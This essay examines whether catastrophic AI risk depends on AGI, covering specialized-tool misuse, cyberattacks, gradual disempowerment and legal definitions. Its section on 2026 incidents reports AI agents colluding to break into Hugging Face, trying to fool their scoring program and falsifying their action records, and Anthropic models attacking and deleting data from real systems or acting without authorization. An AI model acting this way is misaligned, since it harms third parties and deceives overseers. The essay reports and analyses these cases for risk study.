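Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, doubt that LLMs are on the way to becoming agents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they draw on joint work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, which calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They compare LLMs with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, all of which connect people who never meet. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is getting a mixture of what thousands of people wrote, although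 it feels like a conversation with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi trace the fear of superintelligence to science fiction and essays from the 1990s, especially those of Vernor Vinge, and note that the fear predates LLMs by at least twenty years.

Farrell and Shalizi's comparison explains a lot about how LLMs affect society. As an argument about control, however, it depends too much on the word "self-motivated". An agent told to keep a website running has a goal, and it can pursue that goal in ways nobody intended. The age of an idea is also a poor guide to whether it is true. And something can escape control without being a person-like agent. Their own examples include markets and bureaucracies, which can do great harm that no individual in them wants and that is very hard to stop. Farrell and Shalizi don't say that AI will be harmless, and they expect a future much messier than the stories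 about all-powerful machines.

### Doubting LLMs and worrying anyway

Steven Byrnes, who argued that imitation cannot teach a model how to keep learning, expects LLMs to plateau before they become dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes. But he is worried about whatever comes after LLMs, and in 2023 he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years at more than 10 percent.

Byrnes made his case in response to a public debate that year on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Byrnes complained that both sides kept changing the subject to LLMs and to dates. If astronomers found a huge meteor on course to hit Earth in 2123, he argued, nobody would deny it was a threat just because it was a century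 away.

Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that LLMs are a dead end, but disagreed that this makes the danger remote. Some researchers are working on cause and effect, others on building in an intuitive grasp of physics, and others on methods few people have heard of. He thought nobody should be 99 percent confident that all these approaches are more than 30 years from success. Thirty years earlier, neural networks had been an obscure corner of AI, and people had boasted about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He was just as opposed to being 99 percent confident that the approaches would succeed within 30 years. He also considered 30 years well within the foreseeable future, since governments plan further ahead than that for the climate and military equipment.

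This is an argument against steps 4 and 6 but not step 5, because the systems Byrnes fears would be at least as capable as people. Thane Ruthenis, who thinks generality will arrive suddenly, has similar views. Both think that current AI is missing something, and that this is a reason to prepare for a kind of AI nobody has yet been able to test.

LeCun shares Byrnes's low opinion of LLMs and agrees that current AI lacks something important, but they disagree about whether anyone will know how to control AI that has it. In the debate, LeCun allowed that human-level AI might arrive by another route within 5 to 20 years, and he thinks he knows, in outline, how to build it so that it stays obedient. Byrnes has studied LeCun's design and believes it would produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people.

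## Catastrophic harm without AGI

Byrnes and LeCun were arguing about machines at least as capable as people, but AI might do enormous harm before anyone builds such a machine. Someone could use a specialized tool as a weapon. An agent that is only partly general could do damage nobody asked for. Or people could slowly lose influence as many separate systems take over the work that companies and governments now need people to do.

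Whether any of this refutes step 5, the claim that only AGI could cause a catastrophe, depends partly on how bad a catastrophe has to be. Carlsmith's argument was about nearly all of humanity permanently losing power. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be far less severe, but most people would still call it a catastrophe.

### Specialized tools in human hands

In 2022, researchers at a company that used AI to look for new drugs published a warning about their own software. The program proposed molecules and normally avoided any that it predicted would be toxic. When the researchers reversed this so that it looked for toxic ones, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

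*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug research, notes that nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily people could redirect the tool but not whether its predictions were right.

The program needed almost no generality. It could not hold a conversation or make a plan, and it represented nothing about the world except molecules, so it had none of the three properties in Carlsmith's argument. The people who ran it supplied the goal. To turn its list of molecules into a weapon, an attacker would have to find out which predictions were correct, obtain materials that governments control, make the substance without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to use it. Known chemical weapons are already deadly enough that a lack of new designs is probably not what has stopped most would-be attackers.

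Biological weapons are more worrying because a disease can spread by itself, so a single successful attack could do far more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence for more than 30 governments. According to BISI's summary of the report, published under the same title, 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure covers what the tools might help with, not how much they would help someone with no laboratory training, who would still face most of the same practical obstacles.

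A chatbot might be able to explain some of the steps that a specialized tool leaves out, which is one reason greater generality makes this danger worse. It still wouldn't have to be an AGI, because the user would provide the motive and do the physical work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse.

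The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, which do not require a laboratory. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that an AI agent finished in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and that criminals can buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, though people chose the targets (Smith, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then.

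These attacks require a broader range of skills than designing molecules, since the agent has to read and write code and carry out a plan with many steps. But cyberattacks can do great damage without AGI. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which contained no AI, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a US government estimate. If losses on that scale count as a catastrophe, step 5 was false before LLMs existed. Killing large numbers of people through a cyberattack would be much harder, because hospitals and power companies have backups and can often run equipment by hand, and defenders can use AI to find faults before attackers do.

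### Agents that broke out of their tests

In all these cases, a person meant to cause harm. In 2026 there were several incidents in which nobody did.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

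Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized the attack was outside their task. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

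The agents believed that the scoring program would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they went to extraordinary lengths to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included it, and if the agents had simply cheated, the scoring program would not have detected it. Some details may still change, because there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

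Anthropic found four incidents of its own, and a later, wider search of about 481 million records of its models' activity found no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but mistakes in the setup had connected them to real systems. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, realized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it deleted some of the company's records. Another model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic ran the same situation again.

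Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation while it broke into real systems. The company's researchers replayed parts of the incident and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence had little effect on what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Unlike the OpenAI agents, they did not coordinate with one another or try to hide what they were doing. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*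 (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than by accident, and the model took actions that nobody had authorized.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes this behavior to how developers train models. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and after reinforcement learning they keep acting as if rewards were still coming. Instrumental convergence could then lead them to seek information and control without being told to, and to cooperate with other agents when they share a goal. Bengio therefore expects the behavior to become more serious as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

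This fits the Hugging Face attack well, since hundreds of agents faced the same obstacle and gained by sharing what they learned. Anthropic's evidence fits less clearly. In the records it examined, biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, and newer models showed less of it. In a simulated exercise like the real ones, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. If misbehavior always grew with capability, the newer models should have acted harmfully more often. But they did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real system. Bengio presents his account as a set of hypotheses, and one year of incidents is not enough to test his prediction.

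The incidents do undermine one reason for believing step 5. In 2021, Chris Thomas compared an algorithm to a hired thug, who is dangerous but always acts on somebody else's orders. These agents had orders, but they broke into other companies' systems without being told to. They were not AGI by any demanding definition, since even the best models released months later failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

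The OpenAI agents also compensated for some of each other's limits. Their weights did not change as they worked, but later agents could read what earlier ones had discovered. According to METR, the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. It may therefore be hard to predict what a thousand agents can do from the limits on what one can learn.

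These incidents still fell well short of catastrophe. Neither METR nor Anthropic reported any deaths. The attack on Hugging Face wound down when many of the agents' test runs ended, which suggests that the agents had no way to keep running outside the test. The models had been asked to hack something in exercises, and Anthropic's were running without the safeguards in its released products. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use. There is now good evidence that partly general agents will sometimes cause unintended harm, but very little evidence that today's agents could do so on a catastrophic scale.

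### Losing influence gradually

The third route is a gradual loss of human influence over economies and governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these institutions serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if things get bad enough. If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, people could lose that leverage without any attack, even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

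In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If AI helped it grow to 1,000 units while the workers' share fell to 6 percent, they would still receive 60. If prices stayed the same, they could buy as much as before, but businesses would have much less reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until many people can no longer afford necessities.

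One remedy is for the government to tax AI and share out the money, but people would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, since Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy. This is probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which is a reason to set up protections early.

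No single system in this scenario has to be general. Drexler's collection of specialized services, which he hoped would be safer than one general agent, could produce the same result. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", so together the systems would need roughly the breadth of an AGI and a lot of physical skill. If robots couldn't do manual work, for example, people would keep some of their bargaining power. A missing ingredient is therefore more likely to delay this route than either of the other two.

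The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggests a related scenario that requires less advanced AI, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could accumulate until society was too fragile to survive a shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of gradual loss of control as a risk that comes from many systems together rather than from a single agent or event. AI already contributes to some of these harms, as Acemoglu pointed out in 2021, but nobody has shown that they are leading to a collapse.

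The evidence for gradual disempowerment is also thin. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure a trend. Workers' share of income stayed steady through a century of new machines, which could even count against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues respond that those machines replaced narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, while AI might take over those too. They suggest watching for this by recording, for instance, what fraction of major business decisions companies leave to AI.

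Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as passive. In the versions by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence leads to another, and hardly anything counteracts the process. Historically, people have gone on strike, formed political movements and decided not to use available inventions. They also act on what they expect to happen. A rumor that a bank is about to fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause a political upheaval long before AI did so.

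Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but he thinks the most serious disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect but do not yet have. If he is right, such conflict might do harm even if AGI never existed, as long as enough people believed it was coming.

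### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have decided, without defining AGI, which AI systems are dangerous enough to regulate. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the 68 terms that the EU's AI Act defines, and AGI is not one of them. The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose" models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large effects on the EU's market or on public health, safety, fundamental rights and the like, arising from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard compares models with other models, not with people, so it rises as the technology improves. The examples of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* include easier access to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control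 and models that copy themselves.

Since generality is hard to measure, the EU also considers how much computation was used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can contest this presumption, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains.

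*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold, defining a "frontier model" as one designed for generality and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, or about 6 × 10²³ for a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model | Operations in training | General-purpose in the EU | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Frontier model in California |
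|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| LLM like Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| LLM with ten times the weights and text | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM with thirty times the weights and text | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chess program took more computation than the first LLM, but it falls outside both laws because it can do only one thing. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example, and admits that computation is an imperfect measure of generality and capability. The program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules would fall outside both laws for the same reason, though using it to make a weapon would still be illegal.

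California's law also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The incidents of 2026 resemble the second and third of these, but the harm METR and Anthropic describe is far below the threshold. Gradual disempowerment would not count, however bad it became, because it would not happen in a single incident.

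The *International AI Safety Report* has a wider scope. It covers general-purpose AI, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. IISD lists the report's three categories of risk as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including risks to human autonomy). None of these depends on AGI either.

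These definitions show that people can work on catastrophic risk from AI without first agreeing on what general intelligence is. People credited in Bengio and colleagues' report include Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor, as well as two of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The definitions are not evidence that weaker systems could cause a catastrophe, however, because governments can regulate a danger that turns out not to exist.
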